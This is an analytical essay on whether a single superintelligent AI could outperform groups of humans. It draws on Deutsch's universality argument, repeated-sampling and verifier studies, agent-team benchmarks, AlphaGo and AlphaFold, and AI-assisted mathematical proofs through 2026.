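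A fast computer wouldn't by itself help a monkey that has no idea what to do with it. Deutsch argues that people, unlike the monkey, are universal explainers. They can create new explanations and keep improving them, so they can eventually understand anything that can be understood. He regards belief in a being whose thoughts we could never understand, even with unlimited time and memory, as little different from belief in the supernatural.

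Deutsch compares the threshold to a change in how people wrote numbers. With tally marks or Roman numerals, larger numbers require more and more strokes or new symbols. Once people let the value of a digit depend on its position, ten digits were enough to write any whole number. This small improvement produced a sudden jump, and no later system can write more whole numbers. He thinks the step from apes to humans was a similar jump, which would explain why such a small change in the brain had such large effects and why we shouldn't expect another jump.

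In online arguments about AI risk in 2022, defenders of this view used it to reject the idea that humans would be to a superintelligence as ants are to humans. An ant's nervous system may be a universal computer in the mathematical sense, but nobody can teach an ant to program, whereas people invented programming and can learn it. If a concept is too large for someone's working memory, they can write parts of it down. On this view, a superintelligence would be like a very clever person with more speed, memory and attention, and could learn nothing that we could not.

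They also doubted that the extra speed would help much, because many problems get exponentially harder. If each chess position has 30 possible moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a player that examines every line can look only about four moves further if it runs a million times faster. But a player can also improve by judging better which moves are worth examining. Strong human players did well for decades against programs that examined vastly more positions, because the humans had better judgement about this.

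### Whether universality comes in degrees

Critics in the same arguments asked which humans are universal. Would someone with an IQ of 70 discover quantum mechanics, if they had a laptop and stayed young forever? If not, would someone with an IQ of 80, or 90? It would be odd if ten more points only made people faster everywhere on the scale except at one place, where they made people able to understand everything. If the boundary is gradual instead, a mind more universal than the cleverest human's may be possible.

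This is a serious problem for the claim that every human mind is universal. It is a weaker objection to the claim that humanity as a whole is universal, because for each new step a group needs only one member who can take it. But if people differ in what they could ever understand, anyone who holds that humanity is universal still has to explain why no mind could understand more than the most capable humans.

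Deutsch's comparison with numerals has a similar weakness. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but a system designed only for whole numbers can't represent one half. It is universal for one class of numbers, and mathematicians have since found several larger classes. Human language may likewise be able to express everything humans can think, but with only human thought to go on, we couldn't tell whether there is anything else to express.

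Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives an example of learners that do differ in this way. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Suppose the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails. After 300 flips, 100 of them heads, the rule gives 101/302, or about 33%. A human would have noticed the pattern long before and would be nearly certain of heads. More data won't help the rule, because its forecast will only get closer to one third, and more copies won't help because they would all make the same forecast.

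So some learners could never reach a human's level, however many of them there were and however long they had. The question is whether humans are limited in the same way compared with something better. Yudkowsky ranks above us an idealised predictor called a Solomonoff inductor, which considers every pattern that a computer program could produce. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise reports that formal theory contains a maximally intelligent agent. But no physical machine could carry out Solomonoff induction in full, and people have understood it well enough to define it. Unlike Laplace's rule, we can notice that our method is failing and invent another. This is the best point in Deutsch's favour, though it doesn't show that we would always invent the right method.

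A thought experiment from the 2022 arguments tests this intuition. A superior being places you in a simulated universe with eternal youth, unlimited resources and all human knowledge. You must find the way out, which a superintelligence would discover after trying a few thousand options that seemed obvious to it. You may bring in as many people as you like, as long as none is smarter than you. Are you sure you would get out eventually? One person proposed having a great many children. That might well work, because some of the children would be smarter than their parents, but the plan relies on producing better minds rather than on the universality of the first one.

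### Short lives and small memories

Universality also requires more time and memory than anyone has. Someone who read 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day for 60 years, would read about five billion words. If learning an explanation required reading ten times as much, no one could learn it. Different people could each learn a part, as with the classification of finite simple groups, but none of them could understand how all the parts fit together.

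People are already reaching this limit. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite the psychologist Alex Mesoudi's observation that students typically learn no mathematics from after 1900 unless they take a doctorate. Scientists now train for longer and make their main contributions when they are older. Societies respond by specialising. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' model, someone whose brain has capacity *b* and who learns *M* fields can reach a level of only *b*/*M* in each. Someone who learns a single field reaches level *b*, but shares no knowledge with specialists in other fields and so finds it hard to work with them.

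A mind with a hundred times a person's capacity could know a hundred fields as well as their specialists do. In that model, a hundred specialists have as much knowledge between them, but they would have to discover through conversation every connection that the larger mind could notice by itself. Nothing about such a mind is beyond human understanding in principle, because it only has more of what people have. It could still see things that the specialists would miss all their lives.

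### What the two objections rule out

If the culture objection is sound, it defeats one form of the practical claim, that an individual somewhat smarter than a human, starting from nothing, could outdo a whole society. Grace says that human-level intelligence alone would get you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Being twice as clever as anyone else wouldn't give you technology twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the shared stock of knowledge.

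The objection is much weaker when the individual inherits the same culture as the group. An AI system that has learned from humanity's writings starts with much of that culture. It may lack what people learn from customs, or from working in a factory whose methods nobody wrote down, but Grace herself expects AI systems to be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge. If both sides have the same culture, the outcome again depends on their abilities and organisation. The objection would then matter only to the extent that the group keeps adding to that culture faster than the individual can.

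If universality is true, it refutes only the claim that one individual could do something that a group couldn't do even in principle. It gives no reason to doubt that an individual could be faster or cheaper than a group, or could do something the group has no realistic chance of doing. If people would need ten thousand years to work out an explanation, they can understand it in Deutsch's sense, but a mind that could work it out in a week would still outperform them.

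Chimpanzees show that being a universal learner may be worth little in practice. Some people think a chimpanzee's brain is already a universal learner, and that only its short life, small working memory and lack of good teaching keep it from learning mathematics. Most people would say it isn't one, and that humans are therefore different in kind. But if the first group is right, chimpanzees have always been universal learners and still have come no closer to building a rocket.

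## Many attempts by a weaker AI model against one stronger model

Researchers can give a language model the same problem ten thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. Every run starts from the same model with the same instructions and tools, and the runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers can compare thousands of runs of a weaker model with one run of a stronger model. They can also run the weaker model more times to test whether it has a small chance of solving a problem or none, whereas we can't learn from the historical record whether the mathematicians who failed at the Basel problem each had a 1% chance or no chance.

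### How success grows with the number of attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as for a group whose members each try alone. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers make a larger number of attempts, *N*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then work out how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a correct one:

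pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *N* − *c* wrong attempts) / (ways to choose *k* of all *N* attempts)

For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is the average over all problems.

On a single problem, pass@k rises fastest while *k* is below about 1/*p* and then levels off. On a benchmark it usually rises more gradually because the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, and a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 10% in the first group, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and 0.01% in the fourth. With one attempt at each problem, the model solves about 3% of them. It solves 19% with ten attempts, 43% with a hundred, 68% with a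 thousand and 91% with ten thousand. Between ten and ten thousand attempts, each tenfold increase adds roughly a quarter of the problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this kind of growth with models that newer ones have long since overtaken. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with existing tests that can check a fix. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time with one attempt.

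Several attempts by the weaker model could also be cheaper than one by the stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total. With the same supporting software, one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. For a fixed amount of computing, though, which model did better depended on the task. A small Llama model solved more problems than one about nine times its size on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model nearly always did better at competitive programming.

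Brown and colleagues also plotted success against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. The curves for models from the same family had similar shapes, with the weaker models' curves shifted to the right. A shift on a logarithmic scale means multiplication by a constant, so where this pattern holds, a weaker model can solve the same share of problems as a stronger one by making roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts.

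The pattern failed completely in one case, when eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have had a 63% chance of solving it at least once, so the Pythia models' chances must have been far lower on nearly all the problems. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code. If so, the models may mainly have lacked knowledge, much as Franklin's men lacked what the Inuit knew.

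### When the checker makes mistakes

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, but using the right answer requires picking it out from the wrong ones. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that the share for which a small Llama model gave at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When they had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, success rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, because only the final answer had to be correct.

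An automatic checker that is usually right doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In a thousand attempts, a weaker model that is right 5% of the time gives 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. The checker passes all 50 right answers and about 47 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 51% of the time. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the proportion that are right stays the same. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, of which 20 pass, so its accepted answers are right 97% of the time. Even without a checker, one attempt by the stronger model is more likely to be right (60%) than an accepted answer from the weaker one (51%).

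Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in real programming tasks. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, then ran a much more thorough set of tests to see which of the accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the thorough tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

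They also counted the harm done by accepting a wrong program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, it could be best not to use a weak model at all.

The weaker model in the example needs a better checker. For 97% of its accepted answers to be correct, the checker could pass only one wrong answer in 570. Adding a second checker as good as the first would bring the share of accepted answers that are correct to about 95%, but only if the two made mistakes independently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that asking more language models to judge answers can make wrong answers more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots. Condorcet's juries fail in the same way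 when misleading evidence reaches every voter.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports that a stronger model's wrong answers are more likely to pass a fixed check, whereas the example assumed that 5% pass for both models. If 20% of the stronger model's wrong answers passed, its accepted answers would be right 88% of the time, still far better than 51%. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues. A stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot, but because it makes fewer of them, a smaller share of its accepted answers can still be wrong.

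A proof checker that never passes an invalid proof sets no such limit, so the example applies much more to code, plans and arguments than to formal mathematics.

### Tests with newer models

More recent comparisons have had mixed results. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave command-line tasks to small models and to a much stronger one, GLM-5.2. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models released before and after September 2024 on competitive programming problems.

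| Task | Weaker model, several attempts | Stronger model, one attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Lite) | 56% (250 attempts) | 43% | Brown and colleagues |
| Command-line tasks, first benchmark | 84.0% (32 attempts) | 72.8% | *Blind Spots* |
| Command-line tasks, second benchmark | 61.8% (32 attempts) | 62.3% | *Blind Spots* |
| Hard programming problems | 7.0% (10 attempts) | 27.6% | Meng and colleagues |

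In *Blind Spots*, the best small model, with nine billion parameters, matched or beat a single attempt by GLM-5.2 when it was allowed repeated attempts. But GLM-5.2 also improved with repeated attempts, solving 92% of the first benchmark with 32. If both models can try as often as they like, the stronger one stays ahead, though by a smaller margin.

The older models in the last row solved 3.8% of the hard problems on a single attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for them, ten attempts would have solved about 32%. They solved only 7%, so most of their successes were on the same few problems. The newer models also used more computation on each attempt, which may explain part of their advantage.

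Repetition helps most when a model's attempts vary. On questions about laboratory procedures, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) could not distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from Kimi K3 on one attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly better when a perfect judge chose the best of ten. Even with this selection, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, missed about a quarter of the available credit. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on most of the software problems its system failed to solve, none of the attempts was correct, so a better judge would not have helped.

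Some gains from repeated attempts have little value. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly at least once hardly changed over ten attempts, while two weaker models had almost caught up by the fifth. But random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in five attempts 97% of the time. As the number of attempts grew, the weaker models became much less likely than Astra to be right every time, which matters more to anyone who can't check the answer.

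### Whether a better model can do anything new

A stronger model may be able to solve problems that the weaker one never could, or it may only find the same solutions more often. Researchers can test this by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. The base model has learned to continue text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for answers that pass an automatic check, which makes it much more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt.

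Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at first, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

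A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model has a 5% chance of solving the first problem on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving the second. Training raises the first chance to 60% and lowers the second to zero. Averaged over both problems, the trained model succeeds on 30% of single attempts, compared with 3.5% for the base model. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will probably solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

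Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to very hard problems. Of the problems it solved, 24 of 25 in a school-level set and five of six in a harder competition set had at least one sound solution. Programming problems, where guessing rarely passes all the tests, showed the same pattern.

They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient without giving it new abilities. If they are right, a model can look far more intelligent than another on one attempt and still solve nothing that the other could not solve in many attempts. But they found that a smaller model trained on solutions written by a stronger one did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so learning from the stronger model had extended what it could do.

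*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* disputes the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies in more detail. It tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve others. These losses can hide the gains in the total number of problems solved. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, the total rose above the base model's.

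*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new abilities on problems slightly too hard for it. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence. But a base model's failure in 256 attempts doesn't prove that it had no chance, since a model with a one in a thousand chance per attempt would fail all 256 times in 77% of such tests.

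### One agent against a team

Independent attempts leave out what a good organisation adds, which is that members can divide the work and correct one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Yubin Kim and colleagues, tested this with AI agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models and six benchmarks, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

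- agents that worked separately and had their results joined together without any checking
- agents that reported to a coordinator
- agents that debated with one another
- agents that had a coordinator and also talked among themselves

The single agent and the teams had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to split the amount of thinking that a single agent could do alone.

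Teams did best on financial analysis, where a single agent scored 34.9% and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. One member could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

Teams did worst on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the last. The single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative loss of 39% to 70%. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, since looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

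The results on the other four benchmarks were closer, and the average effect across all six was almost zero. Teams tended not to help once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Larger teams also had more to coordinate. In tests with up to nine agents, one model did best in teams of seven and did worse in larger ones.

This supports the division between parallel and serial tasks, but it is limited evidence about large groups. The study used equal budgets, so it tested whether organisation helps when the total amount of thinking is fixed. In a human group, each extra person adds thinking time. Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks each, so their individual results are imprecise.

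Later studies have mostly favoured the single agent under similar conditions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. When both were allowed the same amount of thinking, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless it had trouble using the information it was given. *PACE* (2026) pooled 358 comparisons, half of them from one study, and found that teams did slightly worse on average than one attempt by a single model. Teams did better than one attempt in 37% of the comparisons, but better than a single model that could make several attempts in only 24%.

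Teams haven't shown much benefit with more recent models either. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol designed electricity systems for eight regions, both as a single agent and as a team of agents. The team's chosen design cost the same as the single agent's in five regions and slightly more in the other three. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of written skills could do about as well as a team of specialists while using much less computing. This stopped working when the library held too many skills that were easy to confuse. If one agent can take on every role in a team, the roles probably didn't require much specialisation.

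*WybeCoder* (2026) is an exception. Its agents wrote programs with machine-checkable proofs and built on one another's progress. Continuing one shared attempt was better than starting a second for up to about 1,200 calls to the model, compared with only 22 for an agent working alone. Teamwork thus seems to help much more when a reliable checker can confirm partial progress, as in the earlier ten-step problem.

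### How far this applies to people

The formulas for repeated attempts and imperfect checkers apply to people too, because they don't depend on who makes the attempts. The results measured on AI models are harder to apply to people. Petter Holme (2026) argues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that we should stop reasoning about AI agents by analogy with human society, and the same caution applies to reasoning about people from results on AI agents.

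Runs of one model probably resemble one another much more than people do, because they share the same training. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) had seven models rank the sentences on a page by how important readers would find them. Two rankings by the same model were very similar, with typical correlations between 0.70 and 0.97, and averaging them barely improved accuracy. Combining rankings from all seven models helped more. These results fit the expectation that runs of one model are much alike, but the task was narrow and there was no comparison with people.

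A large group can lose most of the benefit of its size if its members' attempts are too similar. In Miles's model of a company's ideas, if a factor shared by all the attempts caused 90% of the variation in quality, the best of a million would be only about as good as the best of ten independent ones. The 90% is invented, but the example shows why a million runs of one model may be a poor substitute for a million people.

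The runs also all start with the same knowledge, and in these experiments no run uses the results of another. The participants in Polymath8 had spent years learning different parts of mathematics, and each subgroup built on the others' results. For work that takes years, repeated runs therefore probably underestimate what a well-organised group of people could do.

The experiments also overstate how much it helps to make many attempts. Benchmarks mostly consist of problems with known solutions, and the researchers usually have a way to recognise a right answer. People working on an open problem may have neither advantage, and thousands of them can spend years on attempts that nobody knows how to judge.

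## AI systems against groups of human experts

A high benchmark score can't show that an AI system does what no group of people can, because people have already solved most of the benchmark's problems. Contests against expert teams and problems that experts have failed to solve are better tests, provided we know how hard the experts tried. We also need to know why the system did better. It may have thought better than people, worked faster, or used many agents at once, and only better thinking is evidence of quality superintelligence.

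### Five Go champions against AlphaGo

On 26 May 2017 AlphaGo played a team of five Chinese professionals in Wuzhen. All five were world champions, and they could discuss every move. AlphaGo won after 254 moves, according to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*.

The team had no computers and little time. Before the match, a commenter on *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017), a forum thread, assumed the players would need three minutes to discuss any move they didn't agree on at once. That would leave time for only 50 such discussions, and the team played 127 moves. One game at that pace is weak evidence of what five champions could do with a day for each move, as the World had against Kasparov.

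More time would probably not have enabled the champions to win, though. DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, rated this version at 4,858 on an Elo scale, and the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739. Even if consulting one another had made the champions 300 points stronger than the 2016 version, they could have expected to win fewer than 1% of games against this one. The ratings may exaggerate the gap because they come largely from programs playing each other, but AlphaGo had also won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals the previous winter.

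AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself, becoming what Google DeepMind (2017) called "its own teacher." In Wuzhen, David Silver, who led the research, said the version playing there had learned entirely from the games of earlier versions (Okun). Later that year DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any games from the thousands of years people had studied Go, and it reached the strength of the Wuzhen version in 21 days.

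Some of this came from speed. In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, about as many as ninety people would play in fifty years at three games a day each. Each version learned from the one before, so the training resembled cumulative culture on a very short timescale. It worked because the rules of Go determine who wins, which gave the program a perfect verifier.

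Speed also mattered during play. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 when it searched ahead, but at only 3,055 when its neural network chose moves without searching. The champions could not have made up the difference just by taking longer, because they would still have judged positions by what people knew in 2017. The match is therefore some evidence that AlphaGo's thinking was better as well as faster, though only at Go.

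### What people learned about beating Go programs

People can sometimes beat a much stronger player by finding its weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into a kind of position that it misjudged. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program themselves. A strong amateur then learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer help during play.

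In 2024, researchers tried three ways to remove the weakness. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but all of them lost to new attacking programs trained against their defences.

This shows that a player can be superhuman on average and still have gaps that a weaker opponent can exploit. But people had played against strong Go programs for years without noticing this gap. To find it, researchers needed a computer that could play an enormous number of games and an opponent that didn't learn from its defeats. The champions in Wuzhen had neither advantage. A group that gets only one game, or whose opponent corrects its mistakes between games, could not use the same approach.

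### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can work out the shape with methods such as X-ray crystallography, but a single protein may take months or years. Over about fifty years, they published roughly 170,000 structures.

Some researchers tried to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. From 1994 they tested their methods every two years on structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. About a hundred research groups took part in 2020, all with computers and most with years of experience. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the rest. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.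 Experimenters were adding about 14,000 structures a year, and at that rate they would have needed about 14,000 years to produce as many.

Many able people had seriously tried and failed to predict protein structures, but they could already find most structures by experiment. For any one protein, then, AlphaFold was faster and cheaper but did nothing that people could not do. Not all its predictions are accurate. It is also a specialised tool that a team of people designed and trained on 170,000 structures, which makes it a poor example of an individual beating a group.

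A crowd had also done well at this kind of task. In 2011 players of Foldit, an online puzzle game about folding proteins, worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus within three weeks. Specialists had failed to find it for more than a decade. Few of the players had any training in biochemistry, but the game scored every attempt, and experimental data could confirm the result.

### Solved problems and open ones

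Mathematics has produced most of the recent claims and one of the few direct contests between AI models and teams of people. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI gave 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark to eight teams of mathematicians and students, about 40 people. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. But the teams together solved about 35%.

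A group of human experts probably wouldn't outscore the best AI systems on FrontierMath now. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. No group of people has attempted that set under a time limit. But mathematicians wrote the problems and worked out the answers, so each was within reach of at least one person or small team.

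Astra did much worse on problems that nobody was known to have solved. Epoch also compiled 68 open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget. The two sets differ in more than whether people had solved them, so the drop from 97.6% to 3% doesn't measure how much harder it is to solve a problem that nobody has solved before. But a model that thought far better than every mathematician should have solved more than two.

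An AI's solutions to open problems are weak evidence that it can outdo groups of experts unless we know how hard people had tried to solve them. In 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, marks one as open when he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports his reply that GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he had missed.

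On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s, and the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. Many specialists had worked on both. For most of the other problems, nobody has reported how many people had seriously tried to solve them, and a problem can stay open for decades because hardly anyone has tried.

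Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so a huge team of agents probably didn't produce them. But a specialist might have been able to settle some of these questions in a few months and never spent the time. For those questions, an answer in three hours would show only that the model was fast.

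Checking has been slow. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, but OpenAI published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but they did not endorse the release. One mathematician, quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as an editor.

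OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a widely believed hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be, and a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Mathematicians had worked on the Kakeya conjecture for decades and had proved it in up to three dimensions. They had less reason to look for a disproof of the algorithms hypothesis, because nearly everyone believed it. OpenAI has not released the Yang–Mills proof, so it can't yet be counted as evidence.

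### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that the company's agents had found a case where the speed does become infinite in a finite time.

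About 10,000 agents worked on the winning attempt at once. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. The staff later had another program collect each group's most useful ideas, and passed these to the other groups. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

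Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the agents' method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it since Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, which together formed a solution with infinite speed. A smooth outside force drove each layer, but the combined force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame this last obstacle. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 90 years, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been using the right approach for only about five, and they might well have finished the solution themselves.

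The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 100 billion words. Someone who talked at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,500 years to say that much. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 440 such years, and each wrote about twelve times as fast as a person talks. By comparison, a hundred mathematicians working full-time on the problem since 1934 would have spent about 9,200 years on it. The figures are not strictly comparable, because people think a great deal that they never put into words and agents repeat themselves. But they suggest that the agents' speed and number could explain this success without any better thinking.

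The result is good evidence that AI systems can be cheaper than people. The agents used 300 billion tokens on all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, enough to pay one mathematician $200,000 a year for about 32 years. These figures leave out the cost of training the model.

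This is weaker evidence that one individual can outperform a group, because the 10,000 agents worked as a group and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI has not said how a single agent did with the same total computing, so we can't tell whether working as a group helped. In the controlled tests of agent teams, teamwork often didn't help.

Mathematicians are still studying the proof. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

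### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous open problem in mathematics concerns a generalisation of the sum in the Basel problem. Replacing the squares in 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … with some other power *s* gives the zeta function, whose value depends on *s*. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If true, this would determine how closely the primes follow their expected distribution.

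On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 600 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a day later that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the logic. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication and then at least two years for mathematicians to accept a solution.

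OpenAI had claimed in one of its October manuscripts that the zeta function has no zeros where the real part of *s* is above 7/8. This result now follows from Alpöge's proof, although OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

This is a much harder test than the Basel problem. Mathematicians, including many of the best, had tried for 167 years, and they had computers for the last part of that time. If a thousand made serious and independent attempts, the average chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.3%, since at 0.3% all thousand would fail only 5% of the time. They were never a single organised group, but it is hard to argue that nobody had really tried.

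The extent of Claude's contribution is less clear. Alpöge worked on the problem intensively from 6 October and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several existing methods, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He chose the direction, and Claude proposed important ideas for combining the methods, some of which lay outside his field. He said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

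The success may therefore have come from breadth, which would be a real advantage in the quality of thinking because one mind could see connections that a hundred specialists might miss. But Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the explanation could instead be a long and very fast search. Mathematicians will be better able to judge which explanation is right once they have extracted the ideas from the code. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

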